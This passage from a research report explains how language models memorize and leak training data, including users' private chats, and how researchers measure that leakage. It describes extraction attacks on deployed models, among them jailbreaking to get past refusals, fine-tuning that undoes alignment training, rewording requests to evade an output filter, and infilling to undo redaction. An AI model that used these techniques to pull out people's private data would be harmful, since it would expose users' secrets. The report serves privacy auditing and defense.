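The EDPB puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a developer cannot protect itself by choosing not to look for extractable data. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

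An assessment of anonymity can also go out of date. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification easier, and anonymous data becomes personal again if identification becomes likely enough. This is a difficulty for open models because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Memorized song lyrics in a German court

A German court has treated memorized text as a copy inside the model, though under copyright law. GEMA, which represents composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT had reproduced. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that both memorizing the lyrics in the models and reproducing them in replies infringed copyright, according to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*. The European Audiovisual Observatory adds that the court considered the exception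 for text and data mining clearly inapplicable.

The Munich Regional Court acknowledged that removing the lyrics was difficult, but it still held OpenAI liable and required the company to prevent further infringements, according to Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court GEMA v OpenAI*.

The Munich judgment undermines the argument that weights cannot contain a text because they consist of numbers. It is less relevant to private chats, because popular lyrics, like famous novels, appear all over the web, and copyright does not depend on whether a text identifies anyone. Courts also disagree. A week earlier, the English High Court had found that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because they did not store the pictures. *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a post on the legal blog TechnoLlama, describes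 parts of the Munich court's reasoning as unconvincing.

OpenAI appealed the German copyright ruling in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. MLex reports in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* that the appeal looks likely to focus on whether memorization counts as reproduction.

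### Chat logs as evidence

In another copyright case, The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in a US federal court for using their articles. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The publishers wanted these logs because they might show ChatGPT reproducing memorized text from their articles. As a result, OpenAI had to store millions of private conversations unrelated to the dispute.

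The users were not parties to the case, and nobody had asked for their consent. OpenAI added a note to its policy page that "recent legal developments" might affect retention for some services. The general duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' side a sample of 20 million de-identified chats, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

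A developer can keep a promise to delete a chat within 30 days only if no court orders it to preserve the chat before then. The preservation order did not affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI did not store their chats. If a developer keeps conversations for five years to improve its models' behavior, anyone who persuades a court to order their release can obtain them during that time.

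## Measuring how much training data a model can reproduce

A developer that calls its model anonymous has to measure how easily people can extract the model's training data, and the result depends heavily on the method. For the same model and the same set of Wikipedia passages, the most common test found that 0.6 percent of the passages were extractable, while a more sensitive test found 2.6 percent.

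### Planting invented secrets

A canary is an invented secret that testers plant in training data to find out how easily the trained model reproduces it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a small body of financial news and trained a small language model on it. They then compared how probable the model made this sentence with each possible nine-digit number in it. The planted number ranked first out of a billion candidates and was about 15 times more likely than the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

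From the rank they calculated the canary's exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying candidates in the order the model ranks them. A canary ranked first out of a billion candidates has the maximum exposure, about 30, while one in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1. Exposure can reveal memorization even if the secret never appears in an output. In this example, the model's most likely first digit was 0, but the planted number begins with 2, so someone who simply let the model finish the sentence would not have seen the secret.

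The researchers also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on millions of users' emails. Even a canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which made it about 1,000 times more likely than a random alternative but still far from extractable. The model was tiny by today's standards, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but developers still use the method.

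Canary results depend on how the tester designs the canaries. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails and attached a four-digit code to some of them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the reply and uses the user's message only as context. When the code appeared in both the message and the reply, the model learned to copy it from the message. Even after many repetitions in training, it failed to recall the code when the researchers removed it from the message. When the code appeared only in the reply, the model had nothing to copy from and could memorize the code after a few repetitions.

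This is mildly reassuring for the man with Huntington's disease, because a reply about his illness mostly repeats what he just typed. But if redaction software removed a name from his message and missed it in the reply, the name would appear only in the reply, which is the more dangerous condition.

A canary's measured exposure also depends on the other canaries in the training data. Codes that the team planted twice had clearly raised exposure when the same run contained canaries planted up to 64 times, but their exposure stayed at chance level when every canary appeared just twice. An auditor could therefore conclude that two repetitions are dangerous or harmless, depending on the run. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that a low result under one protocol is not enough evidence of low risk under another.

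### Testing real text

Researchers usually test real training text by taking a 100-token passage, giving the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix), and checking whether it continues with exactly the remaining 50 (the suffix). The model picks the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), so each passage needs only one attempt. Researchers call this discoverable extraction, and developers often report it when they release a model. In one way the test is harsher than a real attack, because it supplies the prefix, and a stranger would not have the first 50 tokens of a private conversation.

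In another way the test is too lenient, as *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) showed. The paper describes a training passage for which the model Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row, then ranked it second at the 37th. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and did not return to the training text, so the test recorded no extraction. But chatbots usually choose among likely tokens at random, in proportion to their probability. With this kind of sampling, the model reproduced the whole suffix in 16.2 percent of attempts.

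Probabilistic extraction measures this risk. If one attempt reproduces the suffix with probability *q*, at least one of *n* attempts does so with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, the same formula as for finding a rare failure in a sample of conversations. To reach a chance of success *p*, an attacker needs

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

attempts. Suppose *q* is 0.1 percent. A 90 percent chance of success then takes 2,302 attempts. The single-query test can still report no memorization for this passage, because one wrong token is enough to fail it. Testers don't have to run thousands of attempts to find *q*. They feed the model the whole passage once, read off the probability it gives to each actual token of the suffix, and multiply.

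Hayes and colleagues applied probabilistic extraction to 10,000 Enron emails from the Pythia models' training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of the emails from the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but 9.04 percent were extractable with enough attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 percent. The choice of test can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher extraction rate than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but a lower one under probabilistic extraction.

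The single-query test can also overstate the risk to a user's data if attackers get few attempts. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the share of passages that could be extracted with near certainty reached the greedy rate only after about 170 attempts per passage. Hayes and colleagues decline to recommend values for *n* and *p* because the tolerable risk depends on what might leak. A small chance of extraction may be acceptable for a stock phrase but not for a credit card number, which a thief can check by trying to use it.

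### Counting near matches

All these tests require an exact match, so a changed comma counts as a failure to extract. Allowing small changes makes the calculation much harder, because the tester has to add up the probabilities of all acceptable variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. Estimating the total by random sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage.

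*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation, about as much as drawing 20 samples. A program builds continuations one token at a time, keeping only the 20 most probable partial ones at each step, and ends with up to 800 complete continuations. It then adds up the probabilities of those within five token edits of the true suffix. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of near-verbatim extraction, because the program may have discarded other close matches.

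The method works because a memorized passage has high probability at nearly every step, and its close variants do too. The researchers tested the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages:

| Passages extracted | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| At least a 0.1% chance per attempt | 1.42% | 2.57% |

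For some passages, the exact-match figure greatly understates the risk of extraction. When the researchers ran Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, 1,289 of the sequences they extracted had no chance of appearing word for word, yet the chance of a near match reached 86 percent for one of them. A typical difference was a space after a dash, which would not matter to someone looking for a person's medical history. Near matching still misses paraphrases, which require matching by meaning.

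### Comparing with text the model never saw

A model may complete a passage correctly because the passage is predictable. Testers can measure how often this happens by running the same test on comparable text that was not in the training data. Many studies omit this control or treat it as an informal check. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues make this control part of the definition of memorization, so a passage counts as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than it gives comparable unseen passages.

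Researchers rank the probabilities the model assigns to control passages, which it did not see in training, and set a cutoff. With 999 control passages and the cutoff at the highest of their probabilities, the test wrongly flags a new unseen passage at most once in 1,000 times on average. A lower error rate requires more controls. The guarantee assumes that the controls are comparable to the passages being tested and were absent from training.

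The researchers applied this to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and, as controls, 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54 percent of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was 1.84 percent, so predictability alone would produce about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the one control passage behind the 0.04 percent figure overlapped with the training data.

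Some prompts work just as well on text the model never saw in training. When the researchers asked the chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat a passage, it succeeded with 70.1 percent of training passages and 70.6 percent of unseen ones, because it was copying the prompt. An automated search also found a prompt that made Llama 2 13B very likely to output a basketball player's remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, which took place long after the model was trained.

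False positives on short text are a particular problem for confidential data, because a name or a diagnosis takes only a few tokens. Canaries partly avoid this problem, since the exposure metric compares the planted secret with alternatives that testers never planted. For real text without good controls, *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) compares the probability of a suffix with and without its prefix. "United States of America" gets a low score because it is likely either way, while the high-scoring sequences had very few web search results.

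Controls can also reveal memorized text that is impractical to extract. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a book its author published after the model's training cutoff. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of the older novel, but only 12.3 percent could be extracted word for word with 95 percent probability within 100,000 attempts. Across the books they tested, the probability cutoffs for counting a passage as memorized ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Someone making a thousand attempts per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to extract a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. The researchers therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for passages that exceed the cutoff and can be extracted within a realistic number of attempts. Which passages are realistic to extract also depends on the attacker's method,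 because beam search can find some low-probability passages with about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

A developer testing private conversations can get better controls than these researchers had by setting aside a random share of the eligible conversations before training and never training on them. The two groups will then differ only by chance. If users tell the same story in several chats, though, some of the controls will contain text that the model has seen, which raises the cutoff and hides memorization. This error only makes a critic's claim of memorization more cautious, but it makes a developer's model look safer than it is. Because the cutoff may be too high, a score below it is not evidence that the model has forgotten a passage.

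### What makes models memorize more

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, showed that more training data can be extracted when the model is larger, the passage occurred more often in training, or the prompt is longer, and later work has largely confirmed these effects. They tested the GPT-Neo family, whose largest model had six billion parameters, on a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sample. The largest model completed 33 percent of passages after a 50-token prefix and 65 percent after 450 tokens. They also ran an early control with GPT-2, which had trained on different data and completed about 6 percent of the sample, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

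Those results came from text that happened to be in the training data, and frequently repeated text differs from other text in many ways. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by inserting passages at random, between zero and 256 times each, into the pretraining data of one- and eight-billion-parameter models. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorize a passage. With the same insertions, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than models trained on 100 billion, so a secret is safer in a larger training set.

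Memorization also depended on when the inserted text appeared. The finished model had not memorized text that appeared only in the first quarter of training. It memorized more when the text appeared only in the last quarter than when the copies were spread throughout. This suggests that models may be more likely to memorize conversations used in post-training, which comes last and uses much less data.

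The measure again affected the result. For some passages, the probabilities showed memorization after four copies, while exact matching showed it only after 16. An attacker's success at extracting personal details depended heavily on what they already knew. After an eight-billion-parameter model had trained on 16 copies of an invented biography, an attacker who knew most of the other facts could extract the missing detail with close to 100 percent accuracy. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse.

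Removing exact duplicates does not fully solve the problem of repetition. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the same biography, and attackers could still recover the details. When the biography was repeated many times, attackers who knew only the name did better against the larger of these models than against one trained on identical copies. A man who describes his illness in a dozen chats, in new words each time, may therefore be at more risk than a count of duplicates suggests.

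Tests can also miss memorization because of how the question is asked or which part of the text is tested. Wei and colleagues inserted chats into the training data from users with random usernames and distinctive personal traits. Given a username, the model did little better than chance at picking the right traits from ten options. Given the traits instead, it picked the right username up to 34 percent of the time for chats repeated 64 times. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found much stronger recall at the beginning of repeated excerpts than at random points, so testers who sample only from the middle of conversations could miss the worst leaks.

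How much training data a model can reproduce may also depend on the type of model. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that these models leaked substantially less personal information than standard models in comparable tests, although using more steps made exact reproduction more likely.

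### Whether learning requires memorization

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that developers sometimes can't stop a model from memorizing without making it worse. Suppose a model is learning to classify questions about medicines as safe or dangerous. Common situations appear many times in its data, but a great many rare ones appear only once. If nothing else in the data indicates the right answer for a rare situation, the model can learn it only from that single example.

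Remembering the answer is useful only if other people will later be in the same situation. The training program can't determine this from one example, so to be as accurate as possible, it has to remember all such answers, including many that will never help anyone.

Feldman defines memorization of an example's answer as the probability that a model gets the answer right after training on the full dataset, minus the probability that it does so when that example is left out. The European Data Protection Board uses a similar comparison to decide whether a conclusion about someone comes from their own records. A model that doesn't memorize can be much less accurate. In one of Feldman's calculations, with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 situations that occur with very unequal frequency, about 17 percent of the examples are the only one of their kind. A model that fails to learn them loses about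 seven percentage points of accuracy.

But the argument concerns only answers, and a model could remember that a certain dose is dangerous without remembering the patient's brother. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) partly addresses this limitation by constructing problems in which every sufficiently accurate model must encode nearly everything about many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. These problems are mathematical constructions, and it is uncertain how closely training on conversations resembles them.

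More examples can reduce a model's need to memorize. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) studied how much information a model must keep about its examples beyond the general pattern. For one simple problem, they proved that this amount falls roughly as *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of features describing each example and *n* is the number of similar examples. With ten similar examples, the model would need to keep about a tenth as much of this extra information as with one. A developer might protect each Huntington's patient better by collecting more conversations about the disease, but it would then have to handle more patients' secrets.

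Feldman's theorem suggests that strict limits on memorization will hurt performance most on rare cases, which are often the ones overseers care about. It does not show that a useful model must be able to reproduce anyone's conversation, so a developer can't cite it to excuse a model whose training chats can be extracted.

### What a credible leakage report contains

Suppose a developer reports that its model reproduces fewer than 0.1 percent of the conversations it was trained on. The reader first needs to know which conversations the developer tested, how it chose them, and at what stage of training the model saw them. If the developer tested 10,000 at random and extracted none, the true rate could still be around 0.03 percent, or 300 conversations in a million. Testing all the pretraining data is often impractical. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues estimated that a full test of one 800-gigabyte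 dataset would take over 30 years on a single graphics processor. A fine-tuning set is usually far smaller, so the developer may be able to test every conversation in it.

The report should also give the length and content of the prompts, the number of queries allowed per conversation, and the chance of success that counts as extraction. "Not extractable" after one greedy attempt is a much weaker claim than "less than a 1 percent chance after 100,000 attempts". The report should also state how many tokens had to match and how many edits the test allowed. The developer should describe the control conversations, explain how it kept them out of training, and publish the rate at which the same test flagged them.

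Finally, the report should give results for the worst-affected records and count sensitive details, such as diagnoses, separately. An average extraction probability of 0.1 percent could mean that every conversation has a 0.1 percent chance of being extracted, or that one in 1,000 is extracted every time. European regulators require the risk to be insignificant for each person, so the developer should state the highest probabilities it found and how many conversations exceeded its threshold.

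## Extraction from deployed models and the safeguards against it

Most people use a model through a chat window or a paid programming interface, so they can't run all the tests that its developer can. The service puts every message into a chat format, the developer has trained the model to refuse some requests, and a filter may block replies that copy a known text. These safeguards greatly reduce leakage in ordinary use, but researchers have still got past them several times. Nearly everything they recovered was already public.

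### Early attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had it generate a large amount of text and picked out passages that were highly predictable for GPT-2 but not for a smaller model or an ordinary compression program. OpenAI checked 1,800 of these passages against the training data and confirmed that 604 appeared there. Sixteen of the 604 contained private individuals' contact details, and one revealed six people's usernames from a chat-room conversation that appeared in a single training document.

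GPT-2 had no training as an assistant, unlike GPT-3.5, which was the model behind ChatGPT when Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. When they prompted it with short pieces of Wikipedia text, only 0.02 percent of the tokens it produced belonged to long passages copied from the web, compared with at least 0.85 percent for a similar model without the chat training. Alignment training seemed to have prevented most of this copying.

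Alignment training mostly hid the text ChatGPT had memorized but did not remove it. In 2023, researchers found that when they gave ChatGPT a long repetitive task, it eventually stopped and sometimes output training text instead. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered 27,171 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. An automated search found phone numbers or email addresses in 9.5 percent of the outputs they checked.

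This attack did not work on GPT-4. A version of it run on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for $113 recovered text from only 23 training documents. The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI before publishing, and that particular attack no longer works.

The researchers counted a passage as training text only if at least 50 tokens of it exactly matched text in a nine-terabyte collection from the web and other public sources. This rule produces few false alarms, but it would have missed any private conversation that ChatGPT output, because such a conversation would not be in the collection.

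### Whole books from four commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. In the first phase, they gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used best-of-N jailbreaking, with a limit of 10,000 altered versions of the request per book. They moved to the second phase only if a reply contained an unbroken match covering at least 60 percent of the text they expected.

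In the second phase, they asked the model again and again to continue, without giving it any more of the book. They stopped when it refused, announced the end of the story or reached the limit on queries. They then counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that came in the right order. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

| Model | Attempts needed to bypass refusal | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of second phase |
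|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers stress that these figures do not rank the models by risk. Each row describes one run, with settings tuned to extract as much text as possible from that model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers extracted more when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, so the four percent figure partly reflects where the refusals began. Even four percent of the novel is about 3,200 words, longer than many private conversations.

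Success also varied greatly between books. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94 percent of three others (*1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*), but most of the experiments recovered no more than ten percent of a book. The researchers had mainly chosen books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorized heavily. One of the 13, *The Duchess War*, failed the first phase on all four models, as did a control novel published after the models were trained. The study shows that safeguards on commercial models could fail badly for particular books, but it does not estimate an extraction rate for training data in general.

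### Recall restored by fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, which can weaken its alignment training. Nasr and colleagues spent about $3 fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 1,000 documents, teaching it to continue a text from its first few words instead of answering as a chatbot. The share of its output that consisted of long passages copied from public text rose from 0.08 to 4.3 percent. When they used passages from their earlier attack as the examples, the share rose to 16.9 percent, and almost none of the copied text came from the examples. The method also worked on GPT-4.

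In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to turn plot summaries into finished prose. They then gave each model summaries of excerpts from 81 other books and had it write every excerpt 100 times. By their measure, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, and the longest single passage exceeded 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors, while models fine-tuned on synthetic stories reproduced much less.

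Their measure counts a word of the book as recovered if it falls within a match of at least five words in any of the attempts. It removes any five-word phrase that also occurs in the summary, then pools the matches from all attempts into one percentage.

A critique published in September 2026 rejected these percentages. A five-word match can occur by chance, and extraction studies usually require about 38 words. The summaries also give the model the characters, the events and their order, so it can reconstruct short phrases from the book without having memorized them. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a marsh, a good writer might well produce "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". The proper control would be to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, which the paper did not do. Even after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, GPT-4o scored 19.4 percent on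 *The Handmaid's Tale*.

The critique also questioned whether anyone could use the method to get a book. The recovered text consists of scattered fragments, and an attacker would need the book itself to write the summaries and put the fragments in order. The experiments on GPT-4o alone cost more than $11,000, by the critique's estimate.

A November 2026 revision of the paper partly addresses this. Liu and colleagues scored books against text that the models had written for unrelated books and got an average of 11.1 percent, compared with 35 percent in the real experiments after fine-tuning on the same author's other books and 49 percent after fine-tuning on Murakami. Chance alone doesn't explain the results. But the control can't measure how much the summaries helped, because the unrelated text came from summaries with different characters and events.

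The researchers also found almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with its excerpt and the longest resulting match. This supports the long matches, which the critique had largely accepted, but is weak evidence about the short ones. Matches of five to nine words made up about three quarters of the coverage in the Murakami experiments. Some individual results are much stronger, such as the one for *Coraline*, where passages of 50 words or more covered 68.9 percent of the book.

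The averages are therefore a poor guide to how much of a book an outsider could obtain. The 460-word passage and the strict 50-token matches in the earlier work on GPT-3.5 are good evidence for the narrower finding that fine-tuning can bring back text that alignment training had suppressed. A test on the open model Llama 3.1 405B also supports this finding. Before assistant training, the model scored as high as 92 percent and reproduced up to 2,680 words in a row. Assistant training reduced its scores to between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, and fine-tuning raised them again to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. Short accidental matches inflate all of these scores, but they can't account for a 2,680-word passage.

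### What each safeguard achieves

Refusal training stops casual requests and makes attacks harder. Extracting text from the Harry Potter novel took about 20 times as many jailbreak attempts with GPT-4.1 as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But a model can refuse only requests it recognizes as forbidden, and the repetitive task that made ChatGPT leak included no request for anyone's data. When a developer sells fine-tuning, customers can use it to weaken the refusals, and Nasr and colleagues expected this to be harder to fix than their first attack.

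Output filters compare a reply with a list of protected texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro has one for copyrighted works, which returns an empty reply and cites the source. This filter interrupted early extraction runs by Ahmed and colleagues, who got around it by changing the model's settings and rewording their request. A filter that looks for exact matches can also miss a passage with a few altered words.

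A filter can block a private conversation, such as the chat of the man with Huntington's disease, only if the developer keeps the text, or at least a digital fingerprint of it, for as long as the model is in use. That is difficult to reconcile with a promise to delete his chat. A blocked reply might also confirm to an attacker who had guessed part of the conversation that it was on the filter's list.

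Rate limits are most useful for passages that the model rarely produces. If a passage has a 0.1 percent chance of appearing per attempt, an attacker needs roughly 2,300 attempts for likely success, which would take a little over three weeks at 100 queries a day. If it appears once in a billion attempts, an attacker would need more than 600 years even at 10,000 queries a day. However, attackers can open more accounts, and the limits in force in 2025 did not prevent the extraction of entire novels, which took several hundred requests each.

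Withholding token probabilities probably protects a private record better than it protects a famous book. Carlini and colleagues used probabilities to pick out memorized text from the rest of GPT-2's output. The researchers who extracted novels didn't need them, because they could compare the output with the printed book. Someone looking for a stranger's diagnosis has nothing to compare it with, and models mix fact with invention. GPT-2, for example, wrote a news story that attributed a real murder to a victim of an unrelated nightclub shooting. Asking repeatedly and trusting whatever recurs is also unreliable, since over 93 percent of the passages recovered from ChatGPT appeared only once.

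Most of this protection disappears if the developer releases the weights or someone steals them. Filters, rate limits and withheld probabilities belong to the service, so a person running the model on their own computers can leave them out. Refusal training is part of the weights, but that person can weaken it by fine-tuning the model, though some obstacle may remain. When Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 70B, the share of copied tokens rose from zero to 1.4 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the version that had never had chat training. They suspected that the chat version contained more memorized text that was difficult to extract.

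A developer that relies on these safeguards should therefore say so in its threat model. The claim that outsiders cannot extract conversations through the service is much weaker than the claim that the weights contain no extractable conversations, and the weaker claim holds only while the weights stay secret.

### From famous books to private conversations

A famous novel is close to the easiest possible target for extraction because the same sentences may appear thousands of times in a model's training data, whereas the man's conversation exists in one copy and nobody quotes it. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads and how much of it the models reproduced. They also found 80 of their 81 books in at least one of two pirated collections.

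Some of the strings extracted in the GPT-2 study came from a single document, but they were repeated within it, so the study doesn't show that one copy is enough for extraction. The least repeated of the random strings that the researchers list occurred ten times, and GPT-2 went through its training data about 12 times, so it processed that string about 120 times. The researchers also tried to recover web links that appeared different numbers of times in a single document. The largest GPT-2 model produced every link they tested that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. Larger models need fewer repetitions, so these thresholds don't apply to current models, but repetition still matters.

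Books are also easier to extract because anyone can look up the opening sentence, and each page the model produces helps it produce the next. An attacker is unlikely to know how the man began his first message. The fine-tuning experiments required a detailed summary of each excerpt, and an attacker who knew enough to write one for the man's conversation would already have most of his secrets.

None of this makes his conversation safe. He may have repeated a phrase from it in other chats, or the developer may have used the conversation several times in post-training. A better test plants information that occurs only once. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) did this with email addresses in fine-tuning text, after checking that the original models did not already produce them. It then gave the fine-tuned models 25,000 prompts and searched the output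 for the addresses. Other prompts might have brought out more, so the number found is a minimum.

Only the developer can run such a test on real conversations, because an outsider has no copy of them to check the output against. The lack of published cases of anyone extracting a private chat from a commercial model is therefore weak evidence that nobody can.

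## Leakage of the conversations used for alignment training

When a developer uses private conversations to improve a model's behavior, the training method largely determines how much of them the model can later reproduce. Models memorize text they are trained to imitate much more readily than text that only helps to score their replies.

### Why post-training data is different

Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets. According to Barbero and colleagues, the open model OLMo 2 had 22.4 terabytes of pretraining text. Its post-training used 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 378,000 for preference learning and 29,900 for reinforcement learning. Developers often train on such small sets several times. In the experiments described below, the number of passes ranges from one to 70.

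Post-training also comes last, but the last conversations used in training are not necessarily the most exposed. That depends on how strongly each example changes the weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions, and planted secret codes that each appeared eight times. When the step size of the weight adjustments stayed constant, codes from the last fifth of training reached the maximum exposure of 13.3, compared with 3.7 for codes from the first fifth. When the step size shrank toward the end, as it does in many training runs, the early codes were more exposed, at 8.8 compared with 1.3 for the late ones.

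Post-training data is formatted with a chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. Developers usually introduce these markers only in post-training, so the model associates them with that data. Anyone who can write the markers directly into a prompt can use them to get the model to reproduce that data.

### Which words the model learns to predict

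Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can compute the loss over the whole conversation or only over the reply. If the loss covers only the reply, the model uses the user's message as context but is not trained to predict it.

The email experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that this protects details that the reply merely copies from the message. In the banking experiment, the protection held even after 64 repetitions. When the message disguised a code as a sequence of fruit names, the code was generally more exposed than one visible in the message but less exposed than one that appeared only in the reply. This case may resemble a conversation in which a patient describes his symptoms and the reply names the disease.

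Details that appear only in the input may still leak a little. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on German hospital records to write follow-up plans, a task that did not require names. When given the 50 tokens before a name in the records, a one-billion-parameter model completed one name correctly, the same number as before fine-tuning. With the name's first letter added to the prompt, fine-tuning raised correct completions from 25 to 91, but the number of different names stayed at 15. This is weak evidence of new leakage, and it applies to reply-only training only if the loss excluded the records.

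If the training loss covers both sides of the conversation, an attacker may be able to recover a user's question from the reply. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, tested this on diffusion models, which can fill a gap anywhere in a text. They fine-tuned two such models on 10,000 pairs of prompts and replies, then supplied a reply and had the model fill in the prompt. One model reproduced 3.36 percent of the prompts word for word and the other 1.78 percent. These figures include any prompts that were easy to guess from the reply, and the tested prompts and replies were short, at most 100 tokens each. Still, if the man with Huntington's disease posted a chatbot's reply in a patients' forum, an attacker might recover more of his question than he meant to reveal.

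Infilling can also undo redaction. When Wang and Asokan fine-tuned the diffusion model LLaDA on Enron emails and then masked only the email addresses, the model restored 40.5 percent of them exactly, compared with 1.4 percent before fine-tuning. Llama 2, an autoregressive model of similar size, recovered about half of the addresses when the researchers had it propose 16 candidates and picked the one that best fitted the surrounding text. A developer that trains on original chats and later releases redacted copies could therefore give attackers the context they need to recover the redacted details.

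### Summaries that bring the user's words back

A developer who excludes users' messages from the loss can still reintroduce their contents by training the model to write summaries of them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, using a booking bot based on Llama 2. At each turn, the bot writes a structured summary of what the user wants, such as an expensive restaurant and a train to London for two, and uses it to search a database. The bot learns to write these summaries but not the user's messages.

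The researchers gave the bot only the label that introduces a summary, had it generate 10,000 continuations, and removed duplicates. About 14 percent of the summaries matched the training data. They then ranked the summaries by the probability the model assigned them, correcting for generally common phrases, and 42 percent of the top 100 matched. When they supplied part of a real summary, the best result was over 70 percent for whole summaries and 100 percent for individual details. This attacker must see token probabilities and already know part of the target's summary, perhaps from a debugging log.

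These percentages overstate the risk to any one person. A guess counted as correct if all its details occurred together in any training summary, so "a train on Friday for two people" could count even though it identifies nobody. The same restaurants, stations and times also recur across bookings. This repetition may explain why the bot memorized details it could have copied from the conversation, unlike the models that saw arbitrary codes in the user's message. Each detail is also repeated in the summaries of later turns, so it appears many times in training even if the user mentioned it once.

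Developers should therefore check all the text in alignment data that a model is trained to write. If a developer trained a chatbot to summarize conversations for its memory feature, the loss could include the man's diagnosis through the summary, even though it excluded his messages.

### Extracting alignment data from open models

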